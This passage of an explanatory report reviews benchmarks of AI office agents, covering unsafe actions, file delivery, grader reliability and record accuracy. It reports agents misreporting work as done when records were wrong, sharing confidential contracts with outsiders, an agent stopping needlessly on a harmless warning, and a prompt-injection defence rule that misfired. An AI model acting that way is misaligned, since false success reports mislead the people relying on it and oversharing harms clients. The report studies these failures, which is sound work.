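This is strong evidence against asking a person about every step, but it bears less on whether to limit what an agent can do. The classifier still let 116 dangerous commands through, and a token with narrow permissions would limit the damage from those. Hyrax also reports that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes, so people do seem to read requests that are worth reading. For a manager, approving one email with its recipient and attachment in view may be more like reviewing a plan than a command. Anthropic's figures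 come from programming, and its posts include no comparable test of office work.

### What ClawsBench varied

Li, Choe and colleagues (2026) measured completion and harm separately on office tasks in *CLAWSBENCH*, which is a different study from ClawBench, the test on live websites. They built mock versions of Gmail, Google Calendar, Google Docs, Google Drive and Slack. They checked these by recording requests and replies from real accounts and comparing the replies with those of the mock services. This exposed 11 recurring kinds of bug, which they fixed before the tests.

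Of the 44 tasks, 20 are ordinary work, and an agent completes one by scoring at least 0.8 out of 1. The other 24 contain a hazard, such as confidential figures that the agent shouldn't forward or an instruction planted in a document, and are scored from −1 to 1. An irreversible harmful action gives a negative score, which counts as unsafe, and doing nothing scores 0.

Li and colleagues varied two kinds of supporting instructions. "Skills" are files that explain the commands for each service. The "meta prompt" is a page of ten rules, five on safety (such as checking who is asking) and five on doing the work properly (such as processing every item). They ran six models in four harnesses, but tested all four versions of the instructions on only five combinations of model and harness. Each cell below gives the share of ordinary tasks completed, then the share of runs on hazard tasks with an unsafe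 action.

| Model and harness | Neither | Skills only | Rules only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, OpenClaw | 0%, 0% | 22%, 18% | 26%, 17% | 39%, 23% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Gemini CLI | 2%, 0% | 26%, 48% | 27%, 13% | 41%, 33% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, OpenClaw | 8%, 4% | 55%, 18% | 62%, 14% | 58%, 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, OpenClaw | 0%, 0% | 58%, 9% | 58%, 15% | 56%, 13% |
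| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Code | 10%, 1% | 56%, 21% | 59%, 15% | 61%, 13% |

Without instructions, the agents were safe mainly because they did almost nothing, and between 39% and 65% of their runs ended within three steps. In one run, Flash-Lite replied that it had no access to the user's email, although email tools were available. Either kind of instruction made the agents useful and dangerous. Even the rules alone raised completion sharply, probably because they also name the commands for sending an email or posting to Slack.

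Adding the rules to the skills raised completion and reduced unsafe actions in four of the six combinations that allow the comparison. With GLM-5 on OpenClaw, for example, completion rose from 48% to 60% and unsafe actions fell from 29% to 23%. In the other two combinations, unsafe actions rose by four or five percentage points. The share of hazard tasks completed safely rose in all six, by 3 to 18 points.

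These gains are promising but uncertain. The margins of error are wide because there were only 24 hazard tasks, and the evidence that the rules offset the risk from skills was statistically reliable in only two of the five full combinations. Li and colleagues wrote the rules after studying failures on mostly the same tasks, so they treat the gains as an upper bound.

One of the safety rules also caused a failure. It told agents to treat instructions inside emails and documents as data, to defend against planted commands. In one task, an email about a contract change said to check a review document first, and that document forbade any amendment until the clients had been notified. Claude Sonnet 4.6 noticed the instruction to check, decided it was only email content, and changed all five contracts.

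### Harnesses that refuse by default

ClawsBench comes closest to testing narrow permissions when it compares two harnesses. OpenClaw, an open-source harness, blocks shell commands unless they are on a list of six, and any exception expires after 30 minutes. Gemini CLI, from Google, relies on a safety checker that allows the action if the checker fails to start. With skills alone, Flash-Lite took unsafe actions in 18% of hazard runs on OpenClaw and 48% on Gemini CLI. It completed only slightly fewer ordinary tasks on OpenClaw, 22% compared with 26%.

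Li and colleagues found this difference in design by reading the source code, and they attribute the gap to it. But the harnesses differ in other ways too, and the researchers never switched the restrictions on and off within one harness. When agents had both kinds of instructions, Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had unsafe rates within three points of OpenClaw's.

Caution came with lower task completion in another case. The mock services displayed a warning that authentication was disabled, and GPT-5.4 on OpenClaw stopped because of it in 39 runs across 21 tasks. The same model on Codex continued despite the warning. GPT-5.4 on OpenClaw had the lowest unsafe rate of any fully instructed agent, 7%, which Li and colleagues attribute partly to these refusals. On Codex, its unsafe rate was 10%, but it completed 59% of ordinary tasks, compared with 53% on OpenClaw.

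### What ShellBench counts as unsafe

ShellBench tests AI agents on everyday personal requests, many of which resemble office work, such as checking freight charges or replying to a clinic. *Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks* (Koc, 2026) announced it in November with results from 53,100 runs on 100 tasks, using 12 models in five harnesses. GPT-6 Astra had the best completion rate, 62.5%. Agents failed at least one safety check in 15.7% of all runs, according to *Even the Best AI Agents Fail Four in Ten Everyday Tasks* (Faisal, 2026).

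*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) now covers 19 models and 84,600 runs, and the share of runs that failed a safety check has risen to 17.1%. The rise comes from the seven added models, which failed a safety check in 19.3% of runs on average. GPT-6 Astra still leads.

Each task starts with a short request and a folder of realistic files, typically 188, some of them outdated or contradictory. An AI judge grades ninety tasks against checklists with 721 criteria in all, 340 on whether the work is right and 381 on whether the agent avoided a harmful or prohibited step. An agent completes a task only if it meets every criterion on that task's checklist.

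A safety failure here is often a bad recommendation or an omission. In 40% of runs on the freight task, agents broke a criterion against recommending a duplicate payment, a wrong invoice total, or a May payment that includes June charges. In 76% of runs on another task, the plan didn't properly cover a child's school pickup. These failures caused no actual double payment or missed pickup, and Koc and colleagues stress that they didn't measure how severe or likely harm would be.

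The judge makes the safety results somewhat uncertain. When people checked a sample of its safety verdicts, they confirmed 81 of 84 passes but only 10 of 17 failures. The true failure rate could be lower, although passes are so much more common that even a small share of wrong ones could hide many failures. The judge was also GPT-6.1 Sol, one of the models in the test, and the four models with the fewest safety failures all come from OpenAI.

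### Whether completing more means more harm

In ShellBench, the models that completed more tasks generally failed fewer safety checks, partly because a safety failure also makes the task incomplete. The table's last column avoids this problem by counting only runs in which all the work was right.

| Model | Tasks completed | Runs failing a safety check | Correct runs failing a safety check |
|---|---|---|---|
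| GPT-6 Astra | 62.5% | 9.4% | 6.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 61.9% | 12.2% | 6.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 58.8% | 9.5% | 4.2% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58.7% | 20.6% | 13.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 47.0% | 16.2% | 14.2% |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 37.0% | 26.0% | 22.9% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 18.8% | 20.6% | 7.9% |

Across all 19 models, agents failed a safety check in 11.2% of correct runs and about 23% of incorrect ones, so correct work and safe behavior tend to go together. But a model's strength is only loosely linked to its safety. Gemini 4 Carbon is a strong model with many safety failures, and GPT-6 Luna, the weakest, rarely broke a safety rule when it got the work right.

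In ClawsBench, among the five best models with full instructions on OpenClaw, the two that completed the most tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 (63%) and GLM-5 (60%), also had the highest rate of unsafe actions, at 23% each. GPT-5.4 completed the fewest tasks of the five and had the lowest rate of unsafe actions. But Flash-Lite had the same 23% rate while completing only 39% of tasks. With so few tasks, none of the differences in completion or safety between pairs of models was statistically reliable.

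The scoring explains much of the disagreement. ClawsBench treats an agent that does nothing as safe, so unsafe actions start at zero and any gain in ability can only add to them. In ShellBench, silence can be a safety failure, and an agent that delivers nothing usually fails every criterion. Muse Wonder Full, a Meta model, failed a safety check in 26% of its runs in Claude Code, but in 18.9% of all its runs there it failed every criterion. Excluding those runs lowers its safety failure rate to about 9%.

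The two results are therefore compatible. Giving an agent the means to act creates new risks, and a more capable model with the same means tends to make fewer harmful mistakes. Risk is also higher when work spans several services. In ClawsBench, agents' completion rate was 23 percentage points lower on tasks that combine several services than on single-service tasks, and their rate of unsafe actions was about 10 points higher, though the multi-service tasks may simply be more complicated.

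In ShellBench, using a better model is the clearest way to improve both task completion and safety. The choice of harness mattered much less on average, with completion between 42% and 45% and safety failures between 16% and 18%. In ClawsBench, adding written rules to skills usually improved both completion and safety.

Neither team varied scopes, approvals or token lifetimes, but their cases suggest which errors such limits could prevent. In all ten runs with skills on one ClawsBench task, Flash-Lite on Gemini CLI shared a whole folder of client contracts, including confidential ones, with outsiders in a single call. A token without permission to share externally would have blocked the call, and an approval request would at least have shown someone the recipients. But writing a note that recommends paying a freight invoice twice needs no special permission, so only a person who checks the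 invoices before paying would catch the error.

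## Delivering the output file

An agent can sign in to every service, call the right tools and calculate the right totals, but still fail to give its colleague a usable file. In the invoice task, the agent builds its spreadsheet in a sandbox, and several more steps must succeed before the colleague can use it to approve payments.

| Stage | What has to happen | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | The agent saves the spreadsheet before its run ends | The file doesn't exist or is empty |
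| Choosing | The final version has the expected name, folder and format | The colleague finds an old draft, or a plain text file instead of an Excel workbook |
| Opening | Excel opens the file and the colleague can edit it | The file is damaged, or its totals are typed-in numbers that don't update |
| Display | The file looks right on the colleague's computer | Characters turn into black squares, or text runs off the page |
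| Sending | A further call uploads the file or attaches it to an email | The file stays in the sandbox |
| Access | The colleague has permission to open the uploaded file | The drive turns the colleague away |

Testers can check the first four stages by looking through a folder after the run. The last two need a recipient, and there is much less evidence about them.

### Missing and empty files

*EVOCOWORK* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed count of missing files. It adapts 240 office tasks from public sources, including OfficeBench, and gives each one fixed input files and an explicit list of files to produce. Sixty tasks require a presentation, 60 a Word document and 60 a spreadsheet. The other 60 are "cross-office" tasks, which require several files that agree with one another, such as a workbook and a report based on its figures. These cross-office tasks account for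 343 of the 532 files required in total.

Programs check the files for correct content, working formulas and consistency, and on some tasks a model also grades the layout. Liu and colleagues count only missing or empty required files as delivery failures, so a package missing one of its six files fails.

The researchers ran Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and the Chinese model GLM 5.3 in four harnesses, once per task. The table gives the share of tasks with a delivery failure.

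| Harness | Sonnet 5, all tasks | Sonnet 5, cross-office | GLM 5.3, all tasks | GLM 5.3, cross-office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 11.7% | 10.0% | 11.7% | 5.0% |
| OpenHands | 10.4% | 11.7% | 56.3% | 51.7% |
| OpenCode | 17.1% | 26.7% | 55.2% | 86.7% |
| mini-SWE-agent | 24.2% | 20.0% | 25.0% | 26.7% |

The best and worst harnesses are 14 percentage points apart for Sonnet and 45 points apart for GLM. With one run per task, a difference of a point or two means nothing, but GLM's gap is far too large to be chance. GLM delivered every required file on 212 tasks in Claude Code and on 105 in OpenHands. Its average score was 42.3 out of 100 in Claude Code, the best of the eight combinations, and 22.2 in OpenHands. A company that tried GLM only in OpenHands could easily conclude that the model was bad at office work.

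The OpenHands harness had the lowest failure rate with Sonnet and the highest with GLM, so failures seem to depend on how a particular model and harness work together. The amount of text that the agents processed may partly explain the failures. Models read and write text in small units called tokens (unrelated to access tokens). On cross-office tasks, GLM used about 377,000 tokens per run in OpenCode and 1.2 million in Claude Code, which suggests that many OpenCode runs ended early. But in OpenHands it used 1.6 million, and half the packages were still missing at least one file.

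The number of files a task requires doesn't explain the failures either. In Claude Code, Sonnet failed to deliver its output on about 12% of the presentation, document and spreadsheet tasks, nearly all of which need only one file. Cross-office tasks need almost six files on average. If each file went missing independently at the same rate, about half of these tasks would have incomplete output, but only 10% did. Missing files seem to be concentrated in a few runs that go badly wrong.

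### Revised harnesses delivered more files and more errors

Liu and colleagues also tested ACE and AHE, two published methods for improving a harness automatically. In both, a model revises the harness using records of practice tasks, while the model that does the work stays the same. Both started from mini-SWE-agent with GLM 5.3. ACE added 72 written rules, such as advice to create files early and leave time to submit them. AHE changed the instructions and the code, for example by adding a reminder every eight model calls. The researchers compared the three harnesses on 120 tasks that neither method had practised on.

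| Harness | Tasks with a missing or empty file | Tasks with every file | Tasks with a wrong fact or calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 32 | 88 | 61 |
| ACE | 26 | 94 | 65 |
| AHE | 22 | 98 | 67 |

Both revised harnesses delivered more files, but more of their tasks contained factual errors. The apparent trade-off between delivery and accuracy is mostly a result of how errors are counted. Graders can't find a wrong total in a spreadsheet that doesn't exist, so extra files give them more places to find mistakes. Liu and colleagues also don't count skipped checks as errors.

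The ratio of tasks with a factual error to tasks with every file delivered was 69% for the original harness, 69% for ACE and 68% for AHE. This ratio is rough, because an incomplete package can also contain errors. Still, it suggests that GLM was about as accurate as before and delivered more of its work.

Some other errors increased faster than delivery improved. The number of tasks with an invalid internal file structure, such as a missing required editable table, rose from 13 to 15 with ACE and to 19 with AHE. These numbers are small and each method ran only once, so chance could explain much of the rise, and perhaps some of the improvement in delivery too. The average score rose by 2.5 points with ACE and 0.5 with AHE. On cross-office tasks, it stayed the same with ACE and fell by 1.7 points with AHE.

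One task required five files for a cafeteria's meal planning. Under the original harness, the agent saved all five before reaching its limit on text. Under ACE, it reached the same limit after 33 model calls with only four files saved, and the missing calendar file reduced its score to zero. The agent had ACE's advice to save early and wrote files directly to the output folder, but it still didn't finish in time.

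AHE added a check for the agent's signal that the work was complete, and this check crashed whenever the model's reply arrived as a list instead of plain text. The crash hit 31 of the 120 runs. In one of them, a shipping-and-tax task, it happened after four model calls, before the agent had saved anything. In some others, the agent had already saved its files, which is how AHE could still have the fewest delivery failures. On the 89 runs that didn't crash, AHE scored 6.4 points higher than the original harness on the same tasks. That is an optimistic estimate of what a repaired AHE would gain, because it leaves out runs based on their outcome.

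### How graders score an empty folder

Liu and colleagues tested whether their graders handle missing work correctly by giving the grader for each task the reference solution, an empty folder, and a set of files with the right names but meaningless contents. All 240 graders gave the reference solution full marks. The graders for presentations and cross-office tasks always gave the empty and meaningless outputs zero.

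The other graders were less reliable. For an empty folder, 53 of the 60 document graders gave the expected zero, but only 27 of the 60 spreadsheet graders did. Another 15 spreadsheet graders gave 5% to 20% of the marks, and the remaining 18 gave a negative score because they deduct points for certain faults even when there is no file. Most of the document graders that went wrong gave credit for leaving the input files unchanged, which an agent that does nothing always achieves.

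The effect on average scores is modest. An agent that delivered nothing on all 60 spreadsheet tasks would gain at most five points out of 100 from the undeserved credit, and the deductions would cancel some or all of that. For a single task, though, a score of 15% could mean a poor workbook or no workbook. This doesn't affect the delivery failure rates, which depend on whether the files exist, not on the marks.

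A grader that handles an empty folder correctly can still be inaccurate on real work. People also scored 60 agent outputs of each kind. The spreadsheet graders' scores differed from theirs by an average of 3.8 points, the smallest gap of any group, and the presentation graders' scores by 9.6 points, the largest.

### Which file counts as the answer

An agent often leaves several files behind, such as drafts, scripts, test output and copies in different formats. In the invoice task, the folder might hold a first version with missing rows, a corrected version, and a summary with amounts rounded to whole euros. A colleague or grader would have to guess which one to use.

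Liu and colleagues avoid this problem by listing the required files in each task. *FDE-Bench* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) leaves the format open, as a customer might. Its 49 cases come from real customer projects, such as planning warehouse stock or forecasting electricity prices. The agent gets a vague request, can question a simulated customer, and has up to 12 hours to produce a solution. Its instructions tell it to choose a suitable format. When the agent stops, a second model searches the agent's folder, picks the file to grade and converts it to the format the grading program expects.

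The rules for this second model amount to a policy on what counts as a submission:

- If the agent has named its final answer, the model must use that file, even if another would score better.
- If the named file is incomplete or contradicts itself, the model takes the most recent complete version that passes the agent's own checks, and records the extraction as partial.
- If several files contain the same decisions, it takes the most precise one, even if the agent named another.
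- It must never submit the customer's input data, which may include a sample solution.
- If the answer is a program, it must copy every module that the program needs, because a working program with a missing module fails and scores zero.

The model may rename columns or rearrange a table, but it may not change the agent's decisions. It can't adjust a number to meet a limit, fill in a value that the grader will check, or write an adapter for a program that doesn't fit. It can correct an identifier only if the task sets no naming rule and there is just one possible match. If the agent breaks the task's naming rule, the model can't correct the error, which can reduce the score to zero.

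Up to five models do the extraction separately, and a score counts only if at least three agree. Of 12,820 extraction attempts, 110 failed. Li and colleagues also had two experts compare extracted files with the originals, and from this they estimate that about 98% of extractions were faithful.

Problems with the format of the answer were rare under these rules. Of 2,646 runs, 548 scored zero, and eight of those had a recorded format error, while 430 broke one of the customer's rules. Format errors were rare partly because the extraction step turns an oddly named or badly arranged file into one that the grader accepts, which a busy colleague may not do. The result is good evidence that agents in this test usually produced a usable answer somewhere in their folder, but weaker evidence that a customer could have found and opened it without help.

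### Damaged, incomplete and uneditable files

In 2025, agents often handed over files that were unusable or incomplete. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 projects that freelancers had completed, in fields such as architecture, video, product design and data analysis. Half of the projects had taken the freelancer more than 11.5 hours. An agent received the original brief and files, and three people judged whether a reasonable client would accept its work in place of the freelancer's. The best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects.

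The researchers sorted the evaluators' written explanations from about 400 evaluations into four groups, and a piece of work could fall into more than one.

| Problem | Share of agents' deliverables |
|---|---|
| Poor quality | 45.6% |
| Incomplete | 35.7% |
| Corrupt or empty files, or an unusable format | 17.6% |
| Inconsistencies between files | 14.8% |

Because the groups overlap, the share of work that was damaged or incomplete is between 36% and 53%. Incomplete work included an 8-second video where the brief asked for 8 minutes, and deliveries that left out source files the client needed. Not knowing the evaluators' software is unlikely to explain why agents delivered unusable formats, since every agent got a list of the formats the evaluators could open.

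Agents now do much better on this test. Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, the current best. The failure shares from 2025 describe agents that failed at least 97% of the projects, so they are a poor guide to how often current agents damage or omit a file.

Word and Excel files were a particular weakness in 2025. *OdysseyBench* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 602 tasks with Word, Excel, PDF, email and calendar files. Each task's details were scattered over several days of conversation between a user and an assistant. The best model, OpenAI's o3, passed 56% of the tasks based on OfficeBench, which made up about half the total, and 61% of the newly written ones.

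Most errors occurred when an agent created or wrote a file, especially a Word document or a spreadsheet. Some came from using the wrong tool. For example, one agent created a PDF with the PDF tool when it should have written the text in Word and converted it. In another run, the agent missed an instruction to analyse a relationship in the data, so it had nothing to save at the final step.

The second example shows why the error counts are hard to interpret. The agent failed when saving the file because it had overlooked an instruction much earlier. Since most office tasks end with writing a file, many kinds of mistake first become visible at that step. The counts are better evidence that agents often ended up without a correct document than that the Word and Excel tools were difficult to use.

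A file can also open without trouble and still be hard to work with. If the agent types the total of the October invoices into the spreadsheet as a number instead of a formula, the total will become wrong without any warning when the colleague corrects an amount. Liu and colleagues replaced formulas with fixed numbers in the reference solutions for seven spreadsheet tasks. The scores fell from 1 to between 0.75 and 0.79, so their graders do penalize this, but an agent keeps most of its marks.

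Across the harnesses Liu and colleagues tested, between 5% and 22% of tasks had a file with an invalid internal structure. The lowest rates came from GLM in OpenCode and OpenHands, which delivered the fewest files, so the graders had the least to inspect. The agent therefore has to test whether the formulas recalculate and whether the tables are real tables, in addition to opening the file and looking at it.

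### Files that look wrong on another computer

Formatting problems were one of the main reasons experts rejected AI work in *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). The OpenAI researchers asked professionals in 44 occupations to turn real pieces of their work into test tasks, which take an expert about seven hours on average. Other professionals in the same occupation then compared an AI system's output with a human expert's, without being told which was which. Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with 47.6% of its work rated as good as the expert's or better.

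The most common reason for rejecting work from Claude, Gemini and Grok was that they hadn't followed the instructions. Gemini and Grok often promised a file and then didn't provide one, or used the wrong format. GPT-5 followed instructions best, and its work was rejected mainly for its formatting.

Rejection in this test means the expert preferred the human's work, so a rejected file wasn't necessarily useless. When other experts reviewed GPT-5's losing entries, their most common verdict was "acceptable but subpar". They rated about 29% as bad or catastrophic, and thought 23% were better than the human's work.

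Over half of GPT-5's PDFs contained black squares. A computer typically shows a square when its font lacks a character, and GPT-5 may have been using a special hyphen that many fonts don't include. Patwardhan and colleagues wrote a general prompt that banned this hyphen, recommended widely available fonts, and told the agent which program to use for creating PDFs. They also required a series of checks before submission:

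1. Convert every page or slide to an image.
2. Look at the images for text that is cut off, overlapping or unreadable.
3. Run a program that looks for blank pages and overlapping objects.
4. Compare the files with what the request asked for.
5. Open every file to make sure it isn't damaged, and remove any extra files.

With this prompt, the black squares disappeared. The share of PowerPoint files with serious formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%, and experts preferred GPT-5's work 5 percentage points more often. The share of agents that looked at images of their own files rose from 15% to 97%.

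The two formatting problems seem to have had different causes. The black squares came from a choice the agent could easily avoid once it knew about the problem, so one instruction was enough to fix them. Most of the PowerPoint errors remained even though nearly every agent now inspected its slides, so GPT-5 evidently couldn't always see or fix what was wrong. Current models handle Office files far better, as their scores on the Artificial Analysis tasks show. The checks are still sensible, since they are much less trouble than sending a colleague a file they can't read.

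### Sending the file and giving access

In all five studies in this section, the agent's job ends once the right file is in the right folder on its own machine, and the testers collect it from there. A refused upload, an email sent without its attachment, or a recipient without permission to open the document therefore can't cause an agent to fail these tests. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their scores describe files in isolated environments and don't cover live applications.

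An invoice agent with permission to upload a file may still save it and wrongly assume that it has been sent. If the agent's closing message links to a file in the sandbox, the task looks finished, but the link doesn't work for anyone else. The GDPval prompt barred agents from linking to their files, because the graders' software didn't support links, and required them to put everything the user asked for in files instead of in the message.

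A colleague may be unable to open a file even after the agent uploads it successfully. If the agent uses a service account, the new spreadsheet may belong to that account, and a colleague who clicks the emailed link will have to request access unless the agent has shared the file. Every tool call succeeded, so the agent gets no error message. Agents can also share files too widely. In ClawsBench, agents shared a folder of confidential contracts with outsiders.

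An attachment avoids the permission problem, because the colleague gets a copy with the email. But the copy won't change if the agent later corrects the spreadsheet on the drive, and the colleague may approve payments from the old one. If the agent sends a link instead, the harness can check after the upload that the recipient's address is on the file's access list. It can also download the file again and confirm that it matches the version in the sandbox. Both checks need only a few extra calls, but the access token must include permission to read the file's sharing settings, which an agent with narrow scopes may not have.

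## Work reported as done when the files or records are wrong

A file can upload and open correctly even though the work in it is wrong. Suppose the invoice agent also has to mark disputed bills in the accounting service. It might report a change as made when the service refused it. It might correct a total in its email but leave the old one in the spreadsheet. Or it might fail to read a scanned invoice and type in a plausible amount. In each case the colleague gets a normal-looking file and a confident message, and has to redo part of the work to find the mistake. Agents rarely point out such errors. In the browser test of Office tasks, 349 of 400 flawed attempts ended without any warning.

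### Records that don't match the agent's report

Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* gives the example of a hotel guest who asks a support agent for a room away from the elevators and ice machines. The agent finds the booking and says it has added the request, but the booking's field for special requests is still empty, and the guest finds out at check-in.

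In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) describe a similar failure at a fictional bank's IT desk. An employee who had been promoted asked for write access to an admin panel. The agent looked up the employee's role, saw that the existing access was read-only, and called the tool that grants access. The tool returned an error because the employee already had access to that application. The agent should have removed the old access, granted the new level and recorded the change in a support ticket. It did none of this and replied, "I've updated your access accordingly."

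Both examples come from Thinkingbox, which runs agents on mock services and grades the resulting records. Its 507 tasks are set at five fictional companies: an online shop, a hotel chain, a car insurer, a bank and a consulting firm. A simulated user, played by a small language model, makes a request and gives missing details only when the agent asks. After the conversation, a program compares the whole database with the correct end state. The run fails if a change is missing, a value is wrong or there is an unwanted extra record. On 30 tasks, a model also checks the agent's closing message, for example whether it told the guest that a quiet room isn't guaranteed.

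Li and colleagues then asked how many of the failed runs a less thorough grader would have accepted. They used 12 of their models, which failed 79,853 of 121,680 runs.

| What a less thorough grader would see | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|
| The agent ended the conversation normally | 84.9% |
| It also called a tool that changes records | 80.9% |
| The last tool reply also contained no error | 67.2% |

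A normal ending isn't always a false claim of success, since an agent might end by explaining that it can't help. But in four in five failed runs, the agent tried to change something and the run ended normally, so a manager who skimmed the log would have little reason to suspect a failure.

In 77.6% of the failed runs, at least one field had the wrong value. In 43.3%, the agent made a change the task didn't call for, and in 25.4% a required change was missing. A run could have all three problems. Agents therefore wrote something wrong to the database more often than they wrote nothing.

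Li and colleagues also gave each failed run one main cause. On average, 79.9% of a model's failures went to "tool usage", meaning that a tool returned an error or a search found nothing and the agent didn't recover. This share probably overstates how often tool problems caused the failure, because the rules check for this group first. A run with an unresolved error lands there even if the agent also broke a company policy. Tool errors are also common overall, and Claude Opus 5 averaged 1.7 per run across successful and failed runs.

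Comparing records also has weaknesses. On the other 477 tasks, an agent passes if the database is right, even if the agent tells the user something false. The comparison also accepts only one end state, so a run can fail even when the user is satisfied. In one run, a customer asked about the status of a ticket for a missing package. The agent found the ticket and described it correctly, and the customer was satisfied. The run failed because the agent didn't put the ticket on hold while the carrier investigated, as the shop's policy required.

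### Passing once and passing twenty times

Li and colleagues ran each model 20 times on every task, each time with fresh records. A model's pass@1 is the average of *c*/20 over all tasks, where *c* is the number of times it passed a task. Its pass^20 is the average of (*c*/20)²⁰ and is meant to show how often all 20 attempts succeed.

| Model | pass@1 | pass^20 | Tasks passed all 20 times | Tasks never passed |
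|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% | 241 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 30.6% | 128 | 45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 46.9% | 231 | 147 |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% | 68 | 31 |

Whether Opus 5 succeeds depends mostly on which task it gets, rather than on luck. If every task were equally hard for it, each attempt would have a 66.5% chance of success, and the chance of all 20 succeeding would be 0.665²⁰, or about 0.03%. If it instead passed some tasks every time and the others never, its pass^20 would equal its pass@1, 66.5%. Its actual pass^20 is 47.5%, much closer to the second case.

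Kimi K3 is much less consistent. It passed 408 tasks on some attempts and failed them on others, with an average success rate of about 55% on those tasks. It passed 94% of all tasks at least once, compared with 79% for Opus. Kimi can therefore do more of the tasks than Opus, but a company could rely on it for far fewer. GPT-6 Astra has almost the same pass@1 as Kimi, but the number of tasks it passed on every attempt is more than three times as high.

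The pass^20 formula gives some credit for near misses. A task that a model passes 19 times out of 20 contributes 0.95²⁰, or 36%, of a full pass, so Kimi has a pass^20 of 17.6% although it passed only 13.4% of tasks every time. Opus's published pass^20 of 47.5% is exactly the share of tasks it passed every time, which would be odd under the same formula unless it had no near misses. The two pass^20 figures may come from different calculations, so it is safer to compare the shares of tasks passed every time, 47.5% for Opus and 13.4% for Kimi.

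About 62% of Opus's failed attempts were on tasks that it never passed, compared with 14% for Kimi, so running a failed task again would help Kimi much more often. But someone has to notice the failure first, and most of these failures look like finished work. The test also resets the records between attempts, while in real work a second attempt starts from records that the first may have changed. A second run of the invoice agent could find a bill already marked as disputed and mark it again, or treat the mark as correct.

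A company can use the same method on its own tasks. If the invoice agent passes all 20 trials, the task is probably one of the reliable ones, but an agent with a true success rate of 86% would also pass all 20 about 5% of the time.

The results also depend on the simulated users, whose wording varies between attempts, so some of the inconsistency comes from the conversation and not from the agent. The simulated users are always cooperative, and real customers who misremember their booking number would probably lower the scores. Newer models are already available and may do better.

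### Changes that end up in the wrong place

An agent can also produce the right content and put it somewhere nobody will look. *STAGE-Claw* (Liang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests this with real calendar, notes, reminders and email applications on a Mac. An AI agent wrote 40 tasks, people checked them, and 11 models attempted each task once. A program then inspected the state of the applications, and a run passed if it scored above 60 out of 100. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, passing 80% of the tasks.

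In one task, an agent running Qwen3.5-Plus had to write a briefing on competitors and schedule the follow-ups. It wrote a good briefing, reconciling conflicting prices and leaving out a competitor that was only a rumour. But it saved the calendar entries as a calendar file and the notes as a text file, instead of adding them to the Calendar and Notes applications. A user who relied on the calendar would have missed every follow-up.

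Liang and colleagues found missing, incomplete or misrouted changes in 95.4% of failed runs. A run could get more than one label, and these runs usually had other faults as well.

| Fault | Share of failing runs |
|---|---|
| Missing, incomplete or misrouted changes | 95.4% |
| Invalid format, such as a wrong file name or a missing field | 75.0% |
| Conflicting or misleading sources handled wrongly | 69.7% |
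| Faulty verification | 59.2% |
| Missing information | 52.6% |
| Work left incomplete | 49.3% |
| Output that should not be there | 44.1% |

The shares add up to about 445%, so a failing run had between four and five of the seven faults on average. An agent that runs out of time while reading its files also leaves the calendar empty, so its run gets the first label even though writing to the calendar wasn't the problem. The 95.4% therefore shows that failing runs nearly always leave the applications in the wrong state, but not that trouble writing to them causes the failures.

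A second experiment suggests that making changes to the records is often not the main obstacle. Liang and colleagues changed the tasks so that agents only had to describe their calendar entries, notes and reminders in text. The average score of DeepSeek-V4-Pro rose from 59.8 to 66.7, and that of Qwen3.5-Plus from 59.7 to 64.6. These gains are much smaller than one would expect if a step that goes wrong in 95.4% of failures were the main obstacle. The researchers attribute the score difference in 13 of the 80 comparisons to the difference between describing a change and making it. It averaged 14 points in those 13 comparisons, or only 2.3 points when spread over all 80. Another seven comparisons involved runs that failed outright, where the difference averaged 77 points.

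Some of the faults may also lie outside the agent. All the failed calls to calendar, messaging and similar tools that Liang and colleagues recorded were runtime errors, and they acknowledge that permissions and the harness can affect the scores. The main results come from one run of each of 40 tasks, so small differences between models mean little.

### Files that disagree with each other

Projects with many files create another problem, because one correction may affect several documents. *DeliverBench* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 11 real projects in fields such as finance, law, auditing and drug safety, reconstructed with 13 experts and divided into 150 steps. It is a separate study from EVOCOWORK, despite the similar author names. The agent keeps the same working folder throughout, so each step builds on the agent's earlier files, including any mistakes. Of the 661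 input files, 423 appear only after the project has started.

An AI judge grades the files after every step and again as a final package. The final grade covers the quality of each file, whether the files agree, and whether the client could accept the package. Claude Opus 5 had the highest final score, 65.0 out of 100, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol with 63.7. All seven systems scored 11.3 to 18.5 points lower on the final package than on the steps.

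A financial due diligence project, in which the agent reviews a company's finances for a client, shows how a correction can get lost:

1. The agent, GLM 5.2 in the Claude Code harness, had a 2026 payment of 4,841.5 in its workbook, in units of 10,000 yuan.
2. New feedback corrected the payment to 4,249.2.
3. The agent revised the workbook and recorded the correct amount in its change note.
4. The schedule of capital spending in the same workbook kept the old amount, and the calculations continued to use it.

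The calculations therefore included a payment that was 5.9 million yuan, or about 14%, too high. The change note made this harder to catch, because a reviewer who read it would assume the agent had made the correction. The same error could happen if a supplier sent the invoice agent a corrected bill. An agent can avoid it by keeping each amount in one cell and having every other table refer to that cell.

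Other agents left similar contradictions between files. In an audit project, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote in its summary that nobody had verified whether the sample was complete, but its detailed workpaper for the same control still described the sample as complete. All seven systems on that project dealt with the reviewer's comments directly, but only four carried the changes into the other affected documents, and only one passed the check on whether a reader could trace the changes across the files.

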